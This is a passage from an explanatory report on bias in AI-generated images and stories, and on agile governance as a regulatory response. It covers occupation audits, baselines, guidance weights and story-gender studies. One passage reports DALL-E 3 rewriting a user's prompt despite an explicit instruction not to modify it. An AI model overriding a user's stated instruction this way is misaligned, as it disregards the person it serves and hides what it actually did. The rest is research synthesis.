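# Algorithmic bias in AI-generated text and images, and agile governance as a response

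## What bias in generated content means, and what agile governance is

Generative AI systems produce text and images in response to a request, or prompt. Developers train them on very large collections of human writing and images, and the output reproduces patterns from those collections, including stereotypes about who does which job and what life in a given country looks like. Bias in generated content means a systematic difference in how that output portrays or treats social groups or political views, measured against a stated baseline. The same set of pictures may show too few women against one baseline and too many against another. Anyone who wants to regulate bias therefore has to decide what the output should look like and how firmly to fix that decision in rules. Some governments set binding duties in advance, while others, most prominently Japan, favour agile governance, in which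 the rules change in repeated cycles as results come in.

### How a model turns a request into output

Older machine-learning systems mapped an input to one of a fixed set of outputs, such as a label. Generative models learn the structure of the data and produce new samples that resemble it, as Klenk explains in *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025).

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the words "The chief executive picked up" a model gives "his" a probability of 80% and "her" 20%. Over many runs, about four stories in five will have a male chief executive. Developers can also make the most likely tokens even more likely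 by lowering a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, which raises "his" from 80% to 94%. If the software always takes the most likely token, every chief executive in this example is a man.

Image models work differently internally but also draw from learned probabilities. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, describes a common design with three parts. A text encoder turns the request into a list of numbers. The core network starts from random noise and transforms it, step by step, into a picture that fits those numbers, which it learned to do by training on captioned images. It works in a compressed format, and a decoder expands the result to full size. Different starting noise gives a different picture,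 so one image of a male chief executive is very weak evidence of bias. An auditor has to repeat the request many times and count how many of the images show men.

### Where bias can enter or grow

*The Gold in Bias* (2026) follows the life of a generative system from data collection to the period after release, looking for the stages at which bias emerges. Six points matter for text and images:

- Developers collect much of the training data from the web, and Western, particularly American, material makes up a disproportionate share of it.
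- Captions and labels teach a model what a word looks like, and people write them unevenly: Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that captions gave the person's gender for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones.
- In the first training the network learns the skews in the data, and Smith and colleagues hold that it often exaggerates them, though researchers dispute how much.
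- Preference tuning moves a model towards answers that people or a reward model rate highly, and so brings in the raters' tastes.
- Sampling settings that favour the likeliest output turn a majority in the learned probabilities into a larger majority in the results.
- Many commercial image systems rewrite the user's request with a language model before the image model receives it.

Smith and colleagues identify two weak spots within the image model itself. If the text encoder links "doctor" mainly with men, the core network starts from that link. Compression can also discard fine detail that is rare in the training data, such as particular skin tones, and the decoder cannot restore it.

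Rewriting is the least visible of the six, since users typically cannot turn it off and the web versions of these products do not show the new wording. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) wrote 280 everyday requests, such as "a living room". They submitted each one to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, first in plain English and then with a named place, in a language of that place. Rewritten requests about the United States stayed closest to the version that named no country. The systems added far more to requests about non-Western places, and much of it came from a narrow set of stereotyped words that recurred across unrelated topics. The researchers then gave the original and rewritten requests to two open image models that have no rewriting step, and concluded that rewriting causes part of the stereotyping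 in the pictures. This test covered only English requests about the US, the UK, Australia and India.

Companies also rewrite users' prompts as a remedy for bias. Hammad and Sowah (2025), in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, typed "A Doctor" into DALL-E 3 and found that the system had expanded it into a paragraph about a South Asian woman in a well-lit clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the system rewrote it anyway, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his forties.

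Some of the clearest evidence about preference tuning concerns biases unrelated to social groups. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) examined OLMo 3, a family of open models with published copies from each stage of training. One chat model showed no lean towards harmless options until preference tuning, when the lean increased sharply. A sister model went through the same stages without acquiring it; its preference data ranked the quality of reasoning instead of the conduct of an assistant. Tuning can also magnify quirks. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested preference models, which stand in for human raters during tuning, on features such as the length of an answer. The models contradicted the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. Preference tuning could plausibly introduce or magnify stereotypes in the same way, but neither study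 measured that.

### Harm by portrayal and harm by decision

Representational harm comes from how a group is portrayed or left out, even when no decision about a person is involved. For example, an image generator might draw every chief executive as a man. Allocative harm occurs when a group loses jobs, money or services, as can happen when a language model that ranks job applicants marks women down.

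Allocative harm is easier to measure than representational harm because a decision has an outcome that an investigator can count. Representational harm is spread across many viewers, few of whom would have grounds for a complaint. It can also lead to allocative harm, since a recruiter who has seen a thousand images of male chief executives may come to expect a man in that role. Klenk suggests that biased portrayals may seem more credible when the output reads as if a person had written it, but this needs to be tested in experiments. Discrimination law developed mainly around decisions and is less suited to a skewed set of pictures.

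### One request, several baselines

*Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models* (2025) defines bias as the difference between how often an attribute appears and how often it would appear in an ideal reference distribution. For a request such as "a picture of a chief executive", this difference is easy to calculate once the ideal distribution has been chosen, but choosing it is difficult.

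According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 33.0% of the 1.8 million chief executives in the US in 2025. The share is much lower at the largest companies. Hinchliffe (2026), in *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies*, reports 11% for the Fortune 500, the biggest American firms by revenue, and 6.8% for the Fortune Global 500, the worldwide list. In the training data for Stable Diffusion, an open image model, Seshadri and colleagues found women in 15.0% of the sampled images whose captions mentioned a CEO. Now suppose a model returns 100 pictures and 20 of them show women.

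| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Verdict on 20 women in 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 30 points too few |
| US chief executives, 2025 | 33.0% | 13 points too few |
| Stable Diffusion's training images | 15.0% | 5 points too many |
| Fortune 500 heads, 2026 | 11% | 9 points too many |
| Global 500 heads, 2026 | 6.8% | 13 points too many |
| The request itself | not stated | none |

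The choice of comparison figure matters less when the output is extreme. Hammad and Sowah generated fifty pictures of a CEO with each of four older models. Two versions of Stable Diffusion produced only men, Meta's Emu produced 98% men, and DALL-E 3, which rewrites requests, produced 78% women. The share of women was below every figure in the table for the first three models and above every figure for DALL-E 3. With only fifty pictures, though, Emu's single woman is hard to distinguish from the Global 500 figure.

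Comparing generated content with the present workforce ties the verdict on bias to a fact others can check, and viewers would learn something true from pictures that match it. But someone has to choose which workforce to use. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, needed an American figure for "cleaner" and found that women are about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but about 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46% and advised caution. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by Finnish statistics and noted that some would fall into a different group in another country. The choice can also change the measured size of a bias. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) found that image generators exaggerated the skew of typically male jobs more than that of typically female ones, by 17.6 points on US labour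 figures and by 11.4 on global ones. The deeper objection is moral. If past discrimination kept women out of the top job, a model that matches the statistics presents the result as normal.

Equal shares avoid that objection because they need no labour or other statistics and make no group the default. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a tool that looks up demographic data for a request and falls back on equal shares for something like "a happy person". But a set of chief executives that is half female gives a false picture of who holds power now, and may hide the inequality that a campaigner wants to show. Equal shares also depend on how the groups are defined. Nizam and Davis use six skin types at about 16.7% each, while a scale with ten steps would give each step 10%. Matching the world population is a possible compromise, but *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*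 (2026), which compares generated faces with United Nations figures, had to assign each country's whole population to one racial group because no global statistics on race exist.

A comparison with the training data is the most useful one for developers because it separates bias already in the data from bias the model has added. Seshadri and colleagues stress that it measures something different from a comparison with the real world, which tests the data and model together. The training-data comparison cannot show whether the output is acceptable, since a model that exactly copied a badly skewed collection would score zero for added bias. Outsiders cannot make the comparison when a company keeps its data secret. The result can also depend on the prompt's wording. One version of Stable Diffusion drew women in 1.4% of its pictures when asked for a photo of a CEO's face, below its 15.0% baseline,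 and in 18.5% when asked for a CEO "at work", above the baseline.

Sometimes the request itself determines who should appear. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup, a men's tournament, where a score should not penalise a system for showing no women. Respecting the request helps prevent over-correction that puts people into scenes where they could not have been. But most disputes about bias concern open requests such as "a picture of a chief executive", which does not mention gender. For these, the developer has to use one of the other baselines.

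In *Not bias-free*, an opinion piece for privacy professionals, Pahl argues that it is mathematically impossible to meet every definition of fairness at once. The conflicts Pahl lists, such as equal error rates against equally reliable predictions, apply to systems that classify people. The reason is simpler for images. A set of images has only one share of women, so it cannot match the training data (15%), the workforce (33%) and equality (50%) at once. Raising the share from 15% to 33% brings it closer to both the workforce and equality but further from the training data, and raising it beyond 33% brings it closer to equality but further from the workforce. Counting women also misses much about how they are portrayed, since half the chief executives could be women and all of those women could be young and smiling.

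### Fixed rules and agile governance

Nizam and Davis accept that people may reasonably disagree about the right target, and ask only that someone declare it so that others can check the output against it. Smith and colleagues add that most research doesn't specify how close to the target is close enough. Without a tolerance, auditors can measure the gap but can't decide whether a system passes. So far AI companies have made most of these choices themselves. A government that gets involved has to decide who chooses the target, who checks the output, and how to change these decisions if they turn out to be wrong.

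Fixed rules are binding duties that lawmakers write in advance and that change only through formal amendment. A statute might require every provider to examine its training data for bias before release, and fine those that do not. Companies know their obligations beforehand, and a court can enforce them. The weakness of fixed rules is that they go out of date. If a law had set the share of women in pictures of chief executives at their 2023 share of those jobs in the United States, which Gupta and Brown give as 31%, the figure would have been wrong by two percentage points by 2025.

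Agile governance means setting goals, monitoring results and revising the rules in repeated cycles with the people affected. For the same pictures, a regulator might set the goal that images of work should not mislead people about who can do it. It could let companies choose and publish their baselines, collect audits and complaints for a year, and then tighten or drop the measures that had not worked. Pahl recommends a similar process inside a company, which involves documenting the data, testing continuously and halting a release if the results get worse. A government can make the review cycle compulsory, so agile governance need not be voluntary. Real systems mix agile governance with fixed rules. The European Union's AI Act is closer to fixed rules, while Japan's guidelines for business are closer to agile governance.

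The reason for the choice is a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980. Society can easily change a technology early on, but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched and hard to change. Klenk sees generative AI as a case of this problem, because the systems are spreading into search engines and workplaces faster than anyone can examine them.

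## Images of people at work

Image generators reached the general public in 2022, and researchers soon began to measure how these systems depicted people. Many started with occupations because a job title such as "nurse" does not specify gender or ethnicity, so the system has to supply both, and because official labour statistics provide a baseline. In an occupation audit, researchers prompt a model for the same job many times, label the people in the pictures and compare each group's share with that baseline.

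### The audits of 2023

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2 and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 for a "photo portrait" of a person in each of 146 occupations listed by the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers captioned the images with another model and counted the gendered words in the captions. Women accounted for 38% of these mentions for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for DALL-E 2. In the same occupations, women made up an average of 47% of the US workforce.

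To see which jobs caused the shortfall, Luccioni and colleagues used a second method that needs no gender labels. They first generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named a gender and an ethnicity, such as "Black woman", and used software to sort them into 24 clusters of similar images. They assigned each picture of a worker to the nearest cluster. The largest cluster, made up mainly of pictures from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender, received 40% of all the pictures of workers. The table divides the occupations into fifths by women's real share of each job and shows the percentage of pictures that fell into clusters associated with the word "woman".

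| Occupations | US workforce | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2 | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5% | 8.5% | 5.3% | 1.4% |
| Second fifth | 26.5% | 15.2% | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Middle fifth | 47.1% | 32.2% | 23.1% | 6.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 68.4% | 54.3% | 46.3% | 21.6% |
| Most women | 86.8% | 83.0% | 78.3% | 56.3% |

Stable Diffusion 1.4 came close to women's actual share of the workforce at both ends of the table but underrepresented women in the middle, among jobs that men and women do in similar numbers. DALL-E 2 underrepresented women throughout. It also produced few images of Black workers. In the fifth of occupations where Black people are most common, they hold 22.1% of the jobs, but only 4.5% of DALL-E 2's images fell into the matching clusters, compared with 16.8% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's.

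Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2023), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, covered only ten occupations, with 100 Stable Diffusion faces for each. Their software labelled every housekeeper, nurse and flight attendant as a woman, and 99% of software developers as white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. White people make up a larger share of American cooks than of American chefs, yet the model drew most cooks as non-white and most chefs as white. Chefs earn nearly twice as much as cooks, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that the images reflect ideas about prestige as well as exaggerating real imbalances, though one pair of jobs is weak evidence for the claim about prestige.

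Bloomberg journalists tested the link with pay more directly in the same year by generating about 5,000 images with Stable Diffusion. They made 300 images for each of seven high-paying and seven low-paying jobs, and the rest concerned crime. According to *Stable Biases*, a deeplearning.ai summary, the images underrepresented women in the prestigious jobs and overrepresented people with darker skin among low-wage workers and criminals.

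The two academic studies reached different conclusions about OpenAI's system. Bianchi and colleagues saw a range of skin tones and both masculine and feminine features in its pictures of workers, and credited the company's safeguards. Luccioni and colleagues found it the most skewed of the three systems they tested. Their counts across 146 jobs deserve more weight than the examples Bianchi and colleagues took from the first page of results. But Luccioni and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI was altering their prompts or whether they were reaching the same model from day to day.

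### What has changed in newer models

Gupta and Brown compared four generations of Stable Diffusion in 2026. They used 20 occupations, half typically male and half typically female, with five wordings of each request and 20 pictures per wording, for a total of 8,000 pictures across the four models. If the pictures had matched the US workforce, about half would have shown men. Men appeared in 77.0% of the pictures from version 1.5, 77.3% from 2.1, 81.0% from SDXL and 70.1% from Stable Diffusion 3 Medium.

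Nearly all of the improvement in the newest model, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, came in typically female jobs, where the average shortage of women fell from 41 percentage points in version 1.5 to 26. In typically male jobs, Gupta and Brown's averages imply a shortage of about 13 points in version 1.5 and 15 in the newest model. Progress also varied between individual jobs. Women hold 82% of social work jobs in the US, and their share of the pictures of social workers rose from 22% in version 2.1 to 55% in the newest model. Women are 48% of American scientists, but they made up no more than 18% of the scientists pictured by any version. The share of people whom the software labelled white rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in the newest model.

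SDXL's poor result may be partly due to the image size used in the test. Its developers designed it for pictures 1,024 pixels wide, but Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512. The same applies to Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, which dates from 2024 and was the newest open model their hardware could run.

*BiasIG* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, found less gender bias than Gupta and Brown did. All its models except Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew the sexes in fairly balanced numbers, though race and age remained skewed. The balanced models included SDXL, so the two audits conflict. Pooling results across jobs cannot explain the conflict. It can make a model that draws only male engineers and only female nurses look balanced, but Gupta and Brown's 81% for SDXL is also a pooled figure. The difference must lie in the prompts, labelling or settings. Neither audit found much progress on race, and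 *BiasIG* also found that models fell back on stereotypes when a picture contained several people.

Commercial systems vary more. Gupta and Brown tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with 20 pictures of each. Men made up 70% of the results, compared with about 84% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same jobs. Every construction worker was a man, as were 16 of the 20 programmers. With so few pictures, the figure for a single job could be off by 20 percentage points. Hammad and Sowah rated Meta's Emu as more balanced overall than two Stable Diffusion models. DALL-E 3 tended to show women, and one of its sets of data scientists included no men. Hammad and Sowah suspect this happened because OpenAI rewrites users' requests.

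Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, tested five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and FLUX.1-dev, and again found systematic bias in gender and ethnicity. None of these audits covers video.

### Labelling people who do not exist

Luccioni and colleagues stress that a generated person has no gender or ethnicity of their own. A label can only record how a viewer or a program classifies the person pictured. Most audits use a program because they involve thousands of pictures.

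Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, which was trained mainly on photographs of real people, and set it to return a label even when it could not find a clear face. One of them checked 50 pictures by eye and agreed with the program on 48. With a sample that small, the true error rate could be from under 1% to about 14%. If it were 14% and every error were a woman labelled as a man, the overall share of men would drop from 76.4% to about 62%, and the main finding would still hold. Their more striking claim, that men are a majority (57.6%) even in pictures of typically female jobs, would not hold, because that share would fall to about 44%. This would still be more than twice men's real share of those jobs, which averages 19%.

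An audit's method can greatly affect its results. Bianchi and colleagues found no male nurses, whereas Gupta and Brown found that 35% of the nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were male. Bianchi and colleagues asked only for faces and labelled them with CLIP, a model that links images to text. They took photographs of real people who had stated their gender and race, averaged CLIP's numerical representations for each group, and assigned each generated face to the group with the closest average. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to interpret prompts, so an association between nursing and women could affect both the picture and its label.

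Seshadri and colleagues also used CLIP, but dropped every picture where CLIP's confidence was below 90%. This removes many mistakes, but it also removes people whose appearance is ambiguous, so the remaining pictures may look more sharply divided than the full set.

Ethnicity is even harder to classify than gender. DeepFace's single "Latino Hispanic" category covers people of very different appearance, and the check of 50 pictures covered only gender. The finding that white faces became more common across the Stable Diffusion generations is therefore based on unverified ethnicity labels.

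The clusters in *Stable Bias* avoid forcing each face into a category, but they measure resemblance to the pictures that the same systems produce for "woman" or "Black", and those pictures may be stereotyped. A woman drawn in an unusual way could therefore be placed in a men's cluster. Klassert and colleagues addressed this problem by building a website where people judge the pictures for bias. Standard bias scores only partly matched these judgements.

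The wording of the request adds further uncertainty. In Seshadri and colleagues' test, "a portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" mostly women. Gupta and Brown report that results varied more between wordings in newer models, with the typical spread rising from 9.6 to 13.3 percentage points. But they had only 20 pictures per wording, and for a job shown as male in half of pictures, chance alone would produce a spread of about 11 points. Their result is therefore weak evidence that newer models are more sensitive to wording, though the advice to test several wordings is sound.

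### Amplification and the training data

Amplification means that output is more skewed than a named baseline. The audits above found amplification relative to the workforce, but the training pictures may have been just as skewed as the output. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) point out in *How I Met Your Bias* that developers should work on the data if the skew is already there, and on training and the way the model generates pictures if the model adds to it.

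Seshadri and colleagues compared output with training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images are public. They chose 62 occupations and generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts. For comparison, they drew 500 training images per occupation from those whose captions named the job. Their measure of amplification is

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images. For engineers, women made up 25% of the training images and 10% of the generated ones. The output was 40 points away from an even split and the data 25 points away, so the amplification was 15 points. Over all occupations and prompts, the average for version 1.4 was 12.57 points.

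This was surprising because a model learns to match its training data, so its output shouldn't be more skewed than the data. Much of the explanation is that captions mention gender mainly when it is unexpected, as in those for female mechanics. The test prompts don't mention gender, so the fair comparison is with captions that don't mention it either. Among the engineer captions with no gender words, women appeared in only 10% of the images, the same share as in the model's output, so the apparent amplification for engineers disappeared.

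Captions and prompts differ in other ways. In captions, "president" often means the head of a company or association, but when a prompt asked only for a president, the image model generated a head of state, often an American one. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to find the captions closest in wording to each prompt. As a last test, they gave the image model the training captions word for word instead of their own prompts.

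| Comparison, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 points |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 points |
| Captions closest to the prompts | 6.76 points |
| Closest captions without gender words | 4.35 points |
| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 points |

About a third of the original gap remains when the captions resemble the prompts. The size of the remainder depends heavily on the prompt's wording. It was 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" a worker, which is not distinguishable from zero, and 8.72 for "a portrait photo of" one. The 0.68 in the last row is a lower bound, because many captions state the gender and the model follows them. Without those captions, the figure was 2.05. The calculation also leaves out jobs in which the output leaned towards one gender and the training data towards the other.

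Most of the gender skew in these two models therefore comes from their training data. Knowing this doesn't help someone who types "an engineer" and gets men in nine of ten pictures. The explanation also covers only the captioned images used in training. Stable Diffusion's text encoder came from CLIP, whose training data is private. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) compared neutral prompts with masculine and feminine versions and found a gender disparity in the encoded text, before image generation began. The disparity appeared in three versions of Stable Diffusion that use two different encoders.

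### Classifier-free guidance

Some of the remaining amplification may arise while the model is drawing. Image models commonly use classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the pull of the prompt. Ho and Salimans introduced it in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). During training, the software hides the caption for a random share of the images, so the network learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without one. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the software combines them:

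guided prediction = prediction without prompt + γ × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The guidance weight γ (gamma) sets the strength of the guidance. At a weight of 1, the model makes its ordinary prediction for the prompt. Higher weights exaggerate the difference between the predictions with and without the prompt. (Ho and Salimans use 0 for the ordinary prediction, so a weight of 2 here is 1 in their notation.) This makes the pictures sharper and closer to the request, but less varied.

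*Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) gives the effect on probabilities:

guided p(image | prompt) ∝ p(image | prompt) × [p(image | prompt) / p(image)]^(γ − 1)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and p(image) is the probability of an image without a prompt. The fraction in brackets is greater than 1 for any image that the prompt makes more likely, so guidance makes that image even more likely.

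A toy model with only two possible pictures, a man and a woman, shows how this can affect a skew. Suppose the two are equally likely without a prompt, and the model has learned a 70 to 30 split for "chief executive".

- At weight 2, the man's score is 0.7 × (0.7 / 0.5) = 0.98 and the woman's is 0.3 × (0.3 / 0.5) = 0.18. Rescaled to add up to 100%, the split is about 84 to 16.
- At weight 3, the software multiplies by the same fractions once more, and the split becomes about 93 to 7.
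- At 7.5, the weight that Gupta and Brown used, men would make up 99.8% of the pictures.

With equal starting chances, a weight of 2 squares the learned shares, just as a temperature of 0.5 does in a language model. Unequal starting chances change the result. If the model also drew men 70% of the time without a prompt, both fractions would equal 1 and guidance would not change the 70 to 30 split. If it drew men 80% of the time without a prompt, a weight of 2 would reduce their share for "chief executive" to about 58%. Guidance exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, and that difference may not favour the majority.

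Real models also depart from the formula because the software applies guidance to noisy, half-finished pictures, and many small pushes do not add up to the ideal result. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (2024) demonstrates this with two well-separated clusters of data. Under the formula, guidance should barely change the output, because each cluster is already distinct. But the clusters overlap in the early, noisy stages, and two standard sampling methods both produced a different distribution from the one the formula predicts. Gupta and Brown's results for nurses also show that the toy model is too extreme. At a weight of 7.5, it would turn a learned split of 60 to 40 into about 95 to 5, yet between 35% and 42% of the nurses were men.

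Experiments support the direction of the effect. Roos and colleagues trained small models on a set of faces in which nearly all the young people were women and nearly all the old people were men. The output followed this pattern more closely as the guidance weight increased. It was less skewed than the training data at low weights with few drawing steps, and more skewed at high weights. They did not vary the weight on Stable Diffusion, so the size of the effect in a large model remains uncertain.

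### Remedies and their costs

The caption problem limits how much balancing the training data, seemingly the most direct remedy, can help. Suppose a developer collects 50 pictures of female engineers and 50 of male engineers. If 45 of the pictures of women are captioned "female engineer" and all the others just "engineer", women appear in only 5 of the 55 pictures captioned "engineer", or 9%. A model trained on this balanced set could still draw mostly men when asked for an engineer. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting captions to resemble what users type, but they did not test this.

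Cleaning data can also cause harm. Luccioni and colleagues report that OpenAI removed explicit images from DALL-E 2's training data and found that this increased bias, probably because the filter took out more pictures of women than of men. The company had to add a further correction.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can change who appears in images. Luccioni and colleagues examined 11 popular models that other developers had adapted from Stable Diffusion. The models' images differed in diversity, and gender and ethnic diversity did not always rise or fall together. A developer who fine-tunes for better gender balance would therefore need to check that ethnic diversity has not fallen. The 11 models were ordinary adaptations, so the results show that fine-tuning affects bias, but not how well a deliberate correction would work.

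Drawing settings can be changed without retraining the model. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of drawing steps from 6 to 250. The share of men rose with the number of steps, from 94.9% to 98.7%. An automatic score for picture quality levelled off early while the skew continued to grow, so stopping sooner would reduce quality only slightly. But even the least skewed setting produced only about one woman in every 20 lawyers. Lowering the guidance weight has a more obvious drawback, since the pictures follow the request less closely.

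Developers can also steer the model towards a chosen mix of people during generation. The best-known method is Fair Diffusion (2023). *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) acknowledges that Fair Diffusion can change the visible proportions, but argues that such methods usually leave the model's underlying representation of a generic person unchanged. A mix that suits the prompt "a doctor" can also be wrong for a historical scene, as Google found with Gemini's images in 2024.

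Users can try to reduce bias by rewording their prompts. Bianchi and colleagues added "from diverse cultures" and got more varied images of software developers and flight attendants, but the faces generated for "terrorist" still looked Middle Eastern. When they asked for "a white poor person", most of the pictures still showed people with dark skin, some now with blue eyes. Rewording also relies on users noticing the problem and correcting it.

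A model that passes an audit can still behave differently in use, because users of open models can change the settings. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, asked Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of white, Asian, Latina and Black women and raised the guidance weight from 3 to 13. A classifier scored how sexualised each picture was. At 3, the four groups had similar scores. From 7 upwards, the pictures of Latina women scored far higher, while scores for the other groups barely changed. An audit would have missed this if it only counted men and women or only tested the lowest setting. Zollo and colleagues propose that researchers identify risky settings in advance and recommend safe ranges to users. They add that it is still legally unclear who must test for such effects when the developer supplies the model and the user chooses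 the setting.

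## Stories written by language models

An image generator has to give every person it draws an appearance, but a writer can leave a character's gender unstated. English makes this especially easy with animals, since a bear can be "he", "she", "it" or simply "the bear". In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) examined how language models handle this choice. They presented the study in June, and the University of Washington publicised it in August.

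### Animals with no stated gender

Finkley and colleagues asked six models to finish a story in up to three sentences. In the opening they supplied, an animal says "I must go to the river" and then arrives there. The researchers used seven animals, four destinations (river, farm, kitchen and store) and two or three temperature settings, and repeated each combination 50 times, which produced 23,800 stories. Using the pronouns that referred to the animal, software identified 9,673 male characters and 513 female ones. In the remaining 57% of stories, the animal was almost always "it" or had no pronoun.

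Two sets of human writing serve as baselines. The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), a data journalism project that Walsh led, recorded the gender of more than 800 animals in about 300 popular children's books. For the same project, 1,327 people completed the river version of the story. The last column of the table gives the female share of the animals, excluding neutral ones.

| Author | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of gendered animals |
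|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 3% |
| All six models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 5% |
| People in the survey | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 25% |
| Popular children's books | 2.6% | 66.1% | 31.3% | 32% |

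The books are an imperfect baseline. Neutral wording is hard to sustain in them, because an author can hardly avoid pronouns over a whole book. They also aren't balanced by gender, and Walsh notes in *Animal characters* that the disparity has not obviously improved in 25 years. The survey is a closer match, since people and models completed the same sentence at the same length. But it used only the river setting, where the models were more neutral than elsewhere. Of their river animals, 65.6% were neutral, 31.6% male and 2.8% female. Finkley and colleagues compare the survey with all four settings and conclude that the models were six times less likely than people to create a female animal. On the river stories alone, the models were just under five times less likely to do so.

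Compared with the survey, the models' river stories use more neutral wording and amplify the skew towards males. If the models had only used neutral wording more often and kept the human ratio of males to females, about 9% of their river animals would have been female, three times the actual share. The models also applied neutral wording unevenly. They avoided gender for nearly all birds and most cats, two of the animals that children's books make female most often, but gave dogs a gender more often than people did. This unevenness doesn't explain the whole skew, which also appears within a single species. When people gave the bear a gender, they made it female about one time in five, while the models did so less than one time in 250.

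Individual models also differed from the average. GPT-5.1 and Gemini used neutral wording less often than people did and wrote far more male animals, clearly amplifying the male bias. OLMo 3 mostly avoided gender, and its few gendered animals had nearly the same mix as those in the survey. A model can therefore use mostly neutral wording without being much more male-centred than human writers.

The measurements have weaknesses, though none large enough to reverse the result. In a check of 200 stories, about one in five characters that the software labelled female were not, so the true number of female characters may be nearer 400 than 513. The survey respondents were readers of The Pudding who chose to take part, and more were women than men.

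Finkley and colleagues call neutral wording a "band-aid fix" that erases female characters, and want models to distribute genders more equally. One could argue that "it" is ordinary English for a bird and excludes nobody, but that defence works better for OLMo 3 than for GPT-5.1. A parent who asked GPT-5.1 for ten of these stories would on average get six or seven male animals, and probably no female one. Finkley and colleagues did not test how children or adults imagine an animal that the story calls "it".

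### StereoTales and how it measures an association

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) examined stories about people for 19 traits at once, including age, religion, education and income. Six of the seven authors work for Giskard AI, a company that tests AI systems and has a commercial interest in finding faults. But the authors released their stories, labels and code so that others can check the results.

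Each prompt asked for a story of about 200 words and specified one trait of the main character, such as being an immigrant, and one of 36 scenes, such as playing chess or going to hospital. The 19 traits have 79 possible values in total, which gives 79 × 36 = 2,844 prompts. Native speakers translated the material into nine other languages, and 23 models wrote one story for each prompt in each language, about 650,000 in total. Three smaller language models then labelled the character's traits in every story, using "unknown" if the text gave no clear evidence. When the researchers labelled 30 stories themselves, they contradicted 4.8% of the automatic labels.

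The prompts included instructions to reveal the character's background and suggested details such as ethnicity, religion and housing. Few people ask for stories this way, so the counts below are probably higher than ordinary requests would produce.

To find the traits that models tend to combine, Le Jeune and colleagues used a measure called lift:

lift = P(b given a) / P(b)

The prompt fixes trait a, and the model chooses trait b. Suppose 12% of all a model's characters work in the arts, but 42% of its non-binary characters do. The lift is 0.42 / 0.12 = 3.5, so the model gives non-binary characters arts jobs 3.5 times as often as it does characters in general. A lift of 1 would mean no connection. The researchers counted an association only if its lift was at least 2 and a statistical test made chance an unlikely explanation.

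A lift threshold of 2 is strict for common traits and lenient for rare ones. If half of all characters and 80% of secretaries are women, the lift is 1.6, so this familiar stereotype falls below the threshold. A trait shared by more than half of all characters can never reach a lift of 2, because no more than 100% of any group can have it. But if 1% of all characters and 3% of farmers cannot read, the lift is 3, even though 97% of farmers can read.

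Lift uses the model's own average output as its baseline, so it shows that two traits go together in the stories, but not whether they do so more often than in the training data or in real life. It therefore cannot measure amplification in the sense used for the image audits.

### Which associations are harmful

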